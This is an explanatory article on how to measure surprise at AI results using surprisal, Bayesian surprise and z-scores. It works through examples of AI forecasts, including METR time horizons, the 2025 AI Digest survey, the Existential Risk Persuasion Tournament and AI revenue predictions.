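# Surprisal, Bayesian surprise and z-scores: measuring how unexpected an AI release was

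## Forecasts, results and beliefs: what there is to measure

Surprisal, the z-score and Bayesian surprise each measure how unexpected an observation was. Surprisal comes from information theory, the z-score from statistics, and Bayesian surprise from research on learning and attention. Each starts from probabilities that somebody held before the observation. They apply directly to AI forecasting, where people publish numerical predictions of benchmark scores, company revenue and many other quantities months before the results are known. When a new model's results are far from the predictions, commentators call them surprising and then argue about what follows, often with different kinds of surprise in mind.

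METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's predictions of the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median AI expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

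There are three things to measure: how improbable the result was given what the panel expected, how far it fell from the forecast, and how much the panellists should now change their beliefs about AI progress. The improbability can't be calculated from a median, because it depends on the chance that each panellist gave to a horizon of about three hours so early in the year. The distance depends on what the result is compared with. The model fell 18 minutes short of the experts' December figure, but it reached nearly double the roughly 1.6 hours that steady growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December would have produced by 8 May. The right change of belief varies from person to person. For example, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and regards that forecast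 as on track.

An improbable result doesn't always give people a reason to change their beliefs. *Human Perception of Surprise* (Chhibber, Goh and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a black cat sitting on a white bench, a rare sight that gives the people who see it nothing to revise. A large forecasting miss can also leave beliefs unchanged. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the year's results with the predictions of 421 survey respondents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI says that chance may explain the gap and that the forecasters as a group have little reason to update.

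### Hypotheses, priors and the forecast distribution

Measuring a change of belief exactly requires stating what the belief is about. A hypothesis, written θ (theta), is a claim about the world that makes some results more likely than others. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses, "slow progress" and "fast progress", and the result x is the next model's score on some benchmark. The forecaster's prior, p(θ), is the probability of each hypothesis before the release, here 75% for slow progress and 25% for fast. The forecaster also needs p(x|θ), the probability of each score if the hypothesis is true. Once the score is known, statisticians call the probability of that score under a hypothesis the likelihood of the hypothesis. The figures below are invented.

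| | Score below 60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if progress is slow | 45% | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| Probability if progress is fast | 5% | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Forecast distribution | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Belief in fast progress after such a score | 4% | 12.5% | 44% | 75% |

The forecast distribution, p(x), is what the forecaster would publish: the probabilities of the possible scores, with the uncertainty about the hypothesis folded in. It is the average of p(x|θ) over the prior:

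p(x) = Σ p(x|θ) p(θ), summed over the hypotheses

For a score of 80% or more, this gives 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 45% = 15%. If θ is continuous, such as a growth rate, an integral replaces the sum. Statisticians call the resulting distribution the prior predictive distribution.

Now the model scores 83%. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, p(θ|x), which is the probability of each hypothesis with the result taken into account:

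p(θ|x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The forecaster's probability of fast progress rises from 25% to 0.45 × 0.25 / 0.15 = 75%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. A score in the top band is nine times as probable under fast progress as under slow, so the odds of fast progress go from 1 to 3 up to 9 to 3, or 3 to 1. A score in the sixties would have lowered the probability to 12.5%.

Real forecasters hold mixtures like this one. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or progress would return to its older rate, and that many of his forecasts were halfway between the two. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. If the two trends are far enough apart, a result in the middle is unlikely under either, so a forecaster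 who predicts the halfway point should expect to miss on one side or the other.

### Densities, bits and log scales

The table groups scores into bands, and each band has an ordinary probability. A time horizon can take any value in a range, and the probability that it is exactly 3.1 hours, with no rounding, is zero. For such quantities, forecasters use a probability density, which is probability per unit of the scale. If the density near 3 hours is 0.3 per hour, a six-minute window there (a tenth of an hour) has a probability of about 3%. Measured in minutes, the same density is 0.005 per minute, and the window's probability is still about 3%.

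So the value of a density depends on the unit and, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Bayes' rule still works with densities because the same unit appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. But any figure computed from p(x) alone changes when the forecaster switches from hours to minutes, even though the forecast and the result are the same.

Surprise measures also often use logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach it, so the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is convenient because the probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the result, and it is measured in bits when the base is 2. The result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of 1 bit. A result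 with a probability of 1 in 8, such as three heads in a row, has 3 bits, and the 15% result in the table has about 2.7. Some authors use natural logarithms, which give surprisal in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Logarithms are also useful for comparing forecasts with results, because many AI quantities grow by multiplication and forecasters reason about them that way. Epoch AI found that many respondents who predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI seemed to extrapolate growth of two to three times a year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The difference of $14.4 billion is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the industry at the time. On a log scale, the miss is a factor of 1.9, or a little over nine tenths of a doubling, which can be compared with misses in other years and on other quantities.

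Forecasts of this kind also tend to be lopsided on an ordinary scale and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a January forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The upper figure is 16 hours above the median and the lower figure is 9 hours below it, but the ratios are similar, at about 1.7 (40/24) and 1.6 (24/15).

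However, equal steps on a log scale are not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's measure with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. For percentage scores, Todd came to see a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%. This is sensible near the bottom of a benchmark, but a model at 60% cannot double its score. The choice of scale is part of the forecast, and no measure of surprise has a definite value until someone makes that choice.

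### One forecast, different updates

A published forecast distribution does not show how the forecaster arrived at it. Its width reflects both ignorance about which hypothesis is true and noise, the scatter in results that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true hypothesis. Results scatter because companies release models at irregular intervals, a test has a limited number of questions, or a particular model happens to suit the test. Both ignorance and noise widen the forecast, but ignorance increases what the forecaster can learn from the result, while noise reduces it.

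A second forecaster might have the same prior as the first, 25% for fast progress, but a low opinion of the benchmark. This forecaster gives the four bands of scores 36%, 30%, 20% and 14% if progress is slow, and 32%, 30%, 20% and 18% if it is fast. Averaged over the prior, these come to 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, the same as the forecast in the table. The two forecasters would therefore publish identical predictions, and a score of 83% would have 2.7 bits of surprisal for both. But if both apply Bayes' rule correctly, that score raises the first forecaster's belief in fast progress from 25% to 75%, and the second's from 25% to 30%.

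The same thing happens on a continuous scale. Suppose the forecast for the logarithm of a time horizon is a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation, or spread, of one doubling. The squares of independent standard deviations add up, so the forecast could combine 0.8 doublings of ignorance about the underlying trend with 0.6 of noise (0.64 + 0.36 = 1), or 0.6 of ignorance with 0.8 of noise. If the result is two doublings above the centre, the best estimate of the trend moves up by 1.28 doublings in the first case and 0.72 in the second.

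Cotra's case has both ingredients. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the median to 24 because progress might recently have sped up. Not knowing whether it had is ignorance about the hypothesis. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The width of that interval mostly reflects noise. More recently, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

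### What each measure needs to know

Neuroscientists met the same ambiguity when they looked for traces of surprise in brain activity and behaviour. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) begin with a person who expects a sunny morning from the weather forecast, opens the curtains and sees snow. The surprise could be that the expectation was wrong, or that the person now has to trust the forecast less. They sort 18 mathematical definitions of surprise into three groups by how much of the observer's belief each definition uses.

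"Observation-mismatch" measures reduce the forecast distribution to a point prediction, such as its mean, and take the distance from that number to the result. On Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast of Epoch AI's respondents was 62% and the best score was 82%. The error is 20 percentage points, regardless of how confident the respondents were.

"Probabilistic mismatch" measures use the probability that the forecast gave to the result and ignore how the forecaster arrived at it. Surprisal, under the name Shannon surprise, is one of these. "Belief-mismatch" measures use the whole belief about the hypotheses. The leading example is Bayesian surprise, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between prior and posterior, which measures how far one probability distribution is from the other. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that neither a point prediction nor the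 full forecast distribution is enough to calculate a belief-mismatch measure. For example, the two forecasters with identical predictions have equal surprisal but very unequal Bayesian surprise.

The z-score is not among the 18 definitions. It is closest to the observation-mismatch group because it uses the distance between the result and the centre of the forecast, but it also needs the forecast's standard deviation, by which it divides that distance. A miss of 20 points gives a z-score of 4 if the standard deviation is 5 points and 1 if it is 20. For a given centre and standard deviation, the z-score is the same whether or not the forecast has a second peak from a rival hypothesis. The two forecasters would also get the same z-score, because it depends only on the result and the forecast distribution.

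Some of these differences vanish in special cases. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable when one is always a strictly increasing function of the other. Squared error and surprisal meet that condition when the forecast is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, so z-scores (with the sign ignored) and surprisal then rank results in the same order. If the forecast has long tails or two humps, the orders can differ. Surprisal alone is not enough to calculate Bayesian surprise, which requires the prior and the probability of the result under each hypothesis. Cotra's three percentiles are enough to calculate a z-score and, if one assumes a shape for the curve, surprisal. To calculate Bayesian surprise, one would also need to know how much of the range between 15 and 40 hours reflected doubt about the trend.

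## Surprisal: how improbable the forecast made the result

Surprisal needs one number from the forecast distribution, the probability p(x) that it gave to the result x:

surprisal = −log₂ p(x)

A result that was certain to happen has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a result with a probability of 1% has about 6.6 bits. The formula goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon wanted to know how few binary digits a message needs, and in an efficient code a message with a probability of 1 in 8 takes three. Edward Samson used the name "surprisal" in a 1951 report for the US Air Force, though people often credit it to Myron Tribus, who used it in a 1961 textbook on thermodynamics.

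### Why a logarithm

Taking the logarithm lets us add the surprisals of independent results instead of multiplying their probabilities. Logarithms are the only continuous functions with this property, f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Suppose a forecaster gave 10% to a new benchmark record and 25% to an unrelated revenue figure, and both came true. The surprisals are 3.3 and 2 bits, and their sum, 5.3 bits, is the surprisal of a single event with a probability of 2.5%. The logarithm adds little when results are considered one at a time, since their probabilities would put them in the same order.

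Surprisals also add when the results are not independent, if the forecaster updates the second probability after seeing the first result. The probability of both results is p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁), so the surprisal of the pair is the surprisal of the first result plus the surprisal of the second given the first. The total is the same whichever result comes first.

Subtracting surprisals compares two forecasts of the same result. If one forecaster gave the result a 20% chance and another gave it 5%, their surprisals differ by 2 bits, because the result was 2² = 4 times as probable under the first forecast. The difference is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with two forecasts in place of two hypotheses.

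### The logarithmic score

Forecasting tournaments grade their participants with the same formula, called the log score or log-loss. The forecasting platform Metaculus used it in the last quarter of 2024 to compare 44 AI bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals did better than the best bot on the questions both answered, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

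The log score suits this purpose because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes a model has a 20% chance of passing some threshold by December, and reports 20%, expects a surprisal of 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. Reporting 10% would raise that to 0.79 bits, and reporting 30% would raise it to 0.76. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a surprisal of −Σ p log₂ q, which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

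Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose each forecaster's score were the probability they had given to the result, with higher scores being better. The same forecaster would expect 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 from an honest report but 0.80 from a report of 0%, and so would do best to exaggerate. Other scores are also proper, such as the Brier score, which uses squared errors. But when a question has three or more possible answers, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper one that depends solely on the probability given to the answer that came true.

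Pooling forecasts by averaging them is also worthwhile, because the logarithm is curved. If two people give a result 1% and 19%, their surprisals are 6.6 and 2.4 bits, an average of 4.5. The average of their forecasts is 10%, which has a surprisal of only 3.3 bits. The pooled forecast's surprisal is never higher than the members' average surprisal, and it is lower whenever they gave the result different probabilities.

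### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions whose answers are now known. They include questions on four AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The probabilities below are the institute's, and the surprisals are calculated from them.

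| | Superforecasters | Surprisal (bits) | Domain experts | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.43 | 21.4% | 2.22 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.80 | 25% | 2.00 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.31 | 43.5% | 1.20 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.44 | 8.6% | 3.54 |
| Total | | 14.98 | | 8.96 |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would give the whole set a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The 6.0-bit difference in surprisal corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour.

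The Forecasting Research Institute reports plain averages of the same probabilities, 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. The average surprisals, 3.7 and 2.2 bits, correspond to probabilities of 7.5% and 21%. These are lower than the plain averages because the logarithm gives more weight to the results that a group thought least likely, here the Olympiad.

The institute describes these as the probabilities of the "achieved outcomes", which for a benchmark could mean a narrow band around the final score or a score at least that high. The second reading fits better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Under such a forecast, 21.4% is about the probability of a score in the high eighties or above, and is far too high for a single percentage point. The Olympiad question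 asked for the year of the first gold medal, so its 2.3% and 8.6% are most naturally read as the chances of gold by 2025.

On that reading, the bits in the table come from tail probabilities, which the next section covers, so they are not quite log scores. A log score would use the probability that each group gave to a narrow band around the result. A tail probability favors high forecasts whenever results turn out high. For example, a forecaster certain that every benchmark score would be 100% would have given "at least 87%" a probability of 1 and received no penalty for being wrong. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, so some of their 6-bit advantage may come from using tail probabilities.

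Surprisal depends as much on the date of the forecast as on the event. The superforecasters' first-round forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, so any higher score would have had a surprisal of more than 4.3 bits. According to Steinhardt, they had missed Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022, and they had raised their forecasts by the final round. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) stayed open until 1 January 2025. The community's forecast was 95% and the result was 94.8%. Little was left to predict by the last day, so a low surprisal at that point is not evidence of foresight in 2021.

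Even with a fixed date, people can disagree about what the result was. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH with a code interpreter, well above the 69.6% that Steinhardt had counted for June 2023. Another replied that the benchmark's designers had assumed no calculator. After publishing its review of 2025, Epoch AI revised the best score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld from 66.3% to 72.6%, so any surprisal calculated from the first figure would have to change too.

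### Four results, but not four independent tests

The likelihood ratio of 65 comes from multiplying the four probabilities as if the results were independent, but they had common causes. Steinhardt found that GPT-4 had set both of the records standing in June 2023, the MATH record with a fine-tuned version and the MMLU record with the ordinary model, shown five examples. The tournament's questions were about 2024, but the same reasoning applies. A general improvement in language models raises scores on mathematics, exams and reading together, so a forecaster who was wrong about the pace of progress would probably be wrong on all four questions.

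A joint forecast could, for example, give a 10% chance to a "fast" world and 90% to a "slow" one. The four results might have probabilities of 60%, 50%, 75% and 20% in the fast world, and 3.7%, 2.4%, 14% and 0.3% in the slow one. These numbers are invented, but their weighted averages match the superforecasters' four published figures. The probability of all four results is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.45%, plus a negligible contribution from the slow world. That is 7.8 bits of surprisal, about half of what it would be if the four results were independent (15.0 bits).

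Taking the results one at a time explains the missing bits. MATH still adds 3.4 bits. But the high MATH score raises the probability of the fast world from 10% to 64%, which raises the probability of the MMLU result from 7.2% to 33%. MMLU then adds 1.6 bits instead of 3.8.

Four events cannot all happen with a higher probability than the least likely of them, so the published figures imply a joint surprisal of at least 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. If both groups had assumed that gold at the Olympiad guaranteed the other three results, the joint surprisal would equal those minimums and the likelihood ratio would be 3.7 instead of 65. If the superforecasters had assumed this while the experts treated the results as independent, the ratio would favour the superforecasters by about 11 to 1 (2.3% against 0.2%). Neither extreme is realistic, but separate forecasts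 can't settle how much better one group did on several related questions. An organiser who wants to know should ask forecasters for some probabilities of the results occurring together.

We also can't tell from four questions about one technology who forecasts better in general. Across the 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. On green technology, the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Perhaps the experts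 in both fields expected more from their technology, and this turned out to be right only for AI.

### Improbable compared with what

Suppose a forecaster has no idea how a model will do and spreads the forecast evenly over 100 score bands, each one percentage point wide. Every result then has a probability of 1% and a surprisal of 6.6 bits, more than the superforecasters' figure for the Olympiad. But no score could surprise this forecaster, who thought every band equally likely.

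A result can be very improbable without being surprising, as the mathematician Warren Weaver argued in 1948 using a hand of bridge. There are more than 635 billion possible hands of thirteen cards, all equally likely, so any hand has a tiny probability (a surprisal of 39 bits), but nobody is amazed by it. Bunescu and Uduehi (2022) retell this example in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, and for the same reason they avoid the word "surprisal" and call −log p(x) the information content. Weaver considered a result surprising if its probability was small compared with those of the alternatives.

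One remedy is to compare the surprisal with its expected value under the forecast. This is the entropy of the forecast distribution:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

In the even forecast, every result has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, equal to the entropy. In the previous section's table, a forecaster gave four bands of scores, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, which makes the entropy 1.9 bits. A score in the top band has a surprisal of 2.7 bits, 0.8 more than expected, while a score in the lowest band has 0.4 less than expected. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this difference between surprisal and entropy as a measure of surprise in 1956.

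Weaver's own surprise index is a ratio, in which the expected probability of the result takes the place of the expected surprisal:

S = Σ p² / p(x)

The sum in the numerator covers every possible result, and p(x) is the probability of the one that occurred. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, points out that the index is exactly 1 when all possible results are equally likely, however many there are. Cook's other example is the number of legs of a randomly chosen person, for which the index is close to 1 for two legs and very large for any other number. In the four-band forecast, the numerator is 0.275, so the index is 1.8 for the top band and 0.8 for the lowest. When results are independent, their indices multiply to give the index of the whole set, so the logarithms of the indices add, as surprisals do.

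The numerator can be hard to calculate. Weaver spent hours on it for the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and called it "a dreadfully sticky mess" in a footnote that Cook quotes. Raymond Redheffer solved it three years later. When the expected count λ is large, the numerator is close to 1/(2√(πλ)). If a forecaster expects 25 new models of some kind in a year and uses a Poisson distribution, the numerator is about 0.057. Exactly 25 releases would give an index of 0.7, even though their surprisal of 3.7 bits sounds like a mild surprise. With 35 releases, the surprisal is 6.5 bits and the index is about 5.

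Bunescu and Uduehi tested whether such corrections improve on plain surprisal. They used language models' word probabilities to represent a reader's expectations, and tried to pick out creative uses of words. These were 400 words that had made news headlines funny, among 3,600 ordinary ones, and 268 unusual metaphors, among 2,412 ordinary words. Plain surprisal did at least as well as any of the corrected measures, and combining plain and corrected measures gave the best predictions. This evidence comes from a very different setting than benchmark scores, but reporting the entropy next to the surprisal takes no extra work and gives readers both pieces of information.

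### How the outcomes are divided

Unlike surprisal, both corrections depend on how the forecaster divides up the results that did not happen. If the Olympiad question is "gold by 2025, yes or no?", the superforecasters' 2.3% has a surprisal of 5.4 bits and a Weaver index of 42. If the question is instead "gold in which year?", and the remaining 97.7% is spread evenly over the 40 years from 2026 to 2065 (an invented spread), the surprisal is still 5.4 bits. But the index falls to 1.06, because gold by 2025 is now about as likely as gold in any single later year. The surprisal exceeds the entropy by 5.3 bits in the yes-or-no version and by less than 0.1 bits in the which-year version.

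Bunescu and Uduehi had the same problem with the metaphor "an infestation of Congressmen". Readers strongly expect a pest, but there are many words for pests and each has a low probability, so the entropy is high and the measured surprise is too small. They grouped the likely words and compared the actual word with the group. A forecaster can likewise group the years after 2025, ideally before the result is known, because a grouping chosen afterwards can make almost any result look surprising. Entropy and Weaver's index also ignore the order of the years, so the earliest year on the list counts the same as one in the middle. Only a measure of distance, such as the z-score, can distinguish them.

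Surprisal depends on how finely people describe the actual result. The even forecast gives every score 6.6 bits with 100 equal bands but 3.3 bits with ten. In a smooth forecast, halving the width of the bands adds about one bit.

For a continuous quantity, the surprisal grows without limit as the bands narrow. People often put the probability density into the formula instead, but the density depends on the unit, so the answer does too. The previous section's density of 0.3 per hour near a time horizon of 3 hours gives 1.7 bits if the horizon is measured in hours, 7.6 bits in minutes and −2.8 bits in days. A negative surprisal makes no sense as a degree of improbability. Subtracting the entropy of the same density removes the dependence on the unit, but the answer still changes if the forecaster switches to a logarithmic scale.

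Two methods give results that don't depend on the scale. A forecaster can name a width in advance, such as "within 10% of the measured horizon", and use the ordinary probability of that band, or we can compare two forecasts of the same result. If a second forecaster had a density of 0.6 per hour at that point, the second surprisal is one bit lower than the first in hours, in minutes and on a log scale, because changing the scale shifts both surprisals by the same amount.

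### A forecast of zero

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a result with a probability of zero has infinite surprisal. No finite amount of success on other forecasts can make up for giving zero probability to something that then happened. In practice a zero often comes from the software. Steinhardt found that the June 2023 result on MMLU fell far outside the distribution from Hypermind, another forecasting platform. A participant recalled in the comments that an earlier version of the site had capped the width of the distributions, which would have stopped people from entering as much uncertainty as they had.

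Very small probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. The difference between 1% and 0.1% is 3.3 bits, nearly as much as the superforecasters' entire surprisal on MATH, and few people can tell such probabilities apart by judgement. A simple protection is to give the original forecast 99% of the weight and spread the other 1% evenly over 100 bands. No result can then have a surprisal above 13.3 bits, and the change adds at most 0.015 bits when the original forecast was good.

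### When an improbable result is surprising

Weaver's index doesn't explain why a hand of thirteen spades would astonish everyone at a bridge table. The hand is exactly as probable as any other, so it has the same surprisal and the same index of 1. The philosopher George Schlesinger made a similar comparison with lotteries in *The Sweep of Probability* (1991). If someone wins a lottery with odds of a billion to one, people shrug, because somebody had to win. If someone wins three lotteries in a row, each at a thousand to one, people suspect cheating, although both events have a probability of one in a billion and a surprisal of 30 bits.

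In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), Paul Horwich argued that a result is surprising if it is improbable on people's assumptions and some other account, not too implausible to begin with, would make it much more probable. A hand of thirteen spades is surprising in this sense because a dealer who stacked the cards might well choose it. Suppose that one deal in a million is stacked, and that one stacked deal in a hundred gives a player all the spades. The hand is then about 6 billion times as probable from a stacked deck as from a fair one, and seeing it raises the odds that someone stacked the deck from one in a million to about 6,000 to 1. Judging surprise this way requires the probability of the result under a rival hypothesis as well as under the forecast, while surprisal requires only the probability under the forecast.

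A result isn't surprising just because someone can invent a hypothesis that makes it certain. Whatever hand a player receives, someone can suggest that the dealer arranged for exactly those thirteen cards, but before the deal there was an equally good hypothesis for each of the other hands. The one-in-a-million chance of a stacked deck has to be divided among all 635 billion hands, so each hand's share is tiny. After an ordinary hand, the likelihood ratio of 635 billion only cancels that division, and the probability of a stacked deck is still about one in a million. Similarly, "the company found a method that scores exactly 83%" would make a score of 83% certain, but before the release there was no more reason to believe it than to believe the same claim about 82% or 84%.

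## Z-scores: how far the result fell from the forecast

Bridge hands have no natural order, but benchmark scores do, so a score can land close to a forecast or a long way from it. The z-score measures this distance in units of the forecast's own spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the result, μ is the centre of the forecast and σ is the forecast's standard deviation. The z-score is positive when the result is above the centre and negative when it is below.

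Most forecasters give percentiles rather than a standard deviation, but readers can convert one to the other if they assume a shape for the distribution. In a normal distribution, the 20th and 80th percentiles each lie 0.84 standard deviations from the median, so the standard deviation is the gap between them divided by 1.68. For the 10th and 90th percentiles, the ends of an 80% interval, the divisor is 2.56.

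Along with the January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon, Ajeya Cotra predicted the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026. The median was $110 billion, the 20th percentile $60 billion and the 80th percentile $300 billion. The $240 billion gap between those percentiles makes σ about $143 billion.

### The choice of scale

That σ can't describe what Cotra believed, because a normal distribution centred on $110 billion with a standard deviation of $143 billion gives a 22% chance of negative revenue. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem. The 80th percentile is five times the 20th, or 2.32 doublings above it, so σ is 1.38 doublings.

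The scale also affects which results look extreme:

| Revenue in December 2026 | Z-score in dollars | Z-score in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| $30.5 billion (no growth since December 2025) | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| $110 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $500 billion | 2.7 | 1.6 |

In dollars, a year with no growth at all would look like an ordinary result. The dollar scale also exaggerates high results.

The logarithmic scale doesn't fit perfectly either. Cotra's 80th percentile is 1.45 doublings above the median and the 20th only 0.87 below it, and a normal curve, which has two adjustable numbers, cannot match three unevenly spaced percentiles. A poor fit can distort a forecast considerably. In an example from Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, one AI researcher gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the curve that earlier analysts fitted to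 the answers put the chance at 99.98%. A rough remedy is to use a separate σ on each side of the median. Cotra's would be 1.04 doublings below and 1.72 above, and a year without growth would then have a z-score of −1.8. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, uses a similar convention for lopsided measurement errors and calls it common but imperfect.

Percentage scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A normal forecast centred on 88% with a standard deviation of 10 points gives a 12% chance of a score above 100%. Statisticians avoid this with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which has no upper or lower limit. On the logit scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 95% to 96.6%.

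### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed is a good example to try these scales on. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The forecasts and results below are from Epoch AI, and the last column is calculated from them.

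| | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 logits |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 logits |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 logits |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 logits |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.93 doublings |
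| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.68 doublings |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches an expert's solution, so a model that beats the expert's solution scores above 1. Public concern is the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Some starting values changed during the survey, after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

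The OSWorld forecast missed by 12.6 percentage points and the SWE-bench Verified forecast by 7.1. In logits the two misses are almost equal, because a percentage point near the top of the scale corresponds to more logits. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Epoch AI mentions estimates that 5% to 10% of the SWE-bench Verified problems are faulty. If 7% are impossible to solve and we measure the odds against a ceiling of 93%, the miss grows from 0.55 to 0.97 logits, nearly as large as the one on Cybench.

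The two big underestimates were partly due to starting values that were too low. The survey gave the best Cybench score as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The same gain in logits from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, reducing the error to 0.61 logits. For revenue, the median respondent predicted growth of 3.4 times from a total that used OpenAI's August figure. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The same growth from that total would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion, reducing the error from 0.93 doublings to 0.48.

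### Disagreement is not uncertainty

These misses can't be expressed as z-scores yet, because the median forecasts have no standard deviation. Eli Lifland explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the published figure is the median of the respondents' own medians. Respondents gave a point forecast and could add an 80% credible interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 35% and 39% of those who answered each numerical question gave a valid interval.

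The spread of everyone's point forecasts is a poor estimate of σ because it measures how much people disagree, and people can agree closely about something that none of them knows well. Suppose three forecasters predict Cybench scores of 60%, 62% and 64%, each with a standard deviation of 12 points. A result of 82% is between 1.5 and 1.8 standard deviations from each of their forecasts. The standard deviation of the three predictions is only 1.6 points, so using it as σ would give a z-score of about 12.

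If we pool the forecasters by averaging their distributions, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts, which *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* sets out for surveys of economists:

pooled variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The spread of the forecasters' means measures only how much they disagree and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) reports that individual uncertainty made up nine-tenths of the pooled variance in an inflation survey when inflation was on target. With those proportions, a result one pooled standard deviation from the centre would be more than three standard deviations away if the standard deviation were calculated from the means alone.

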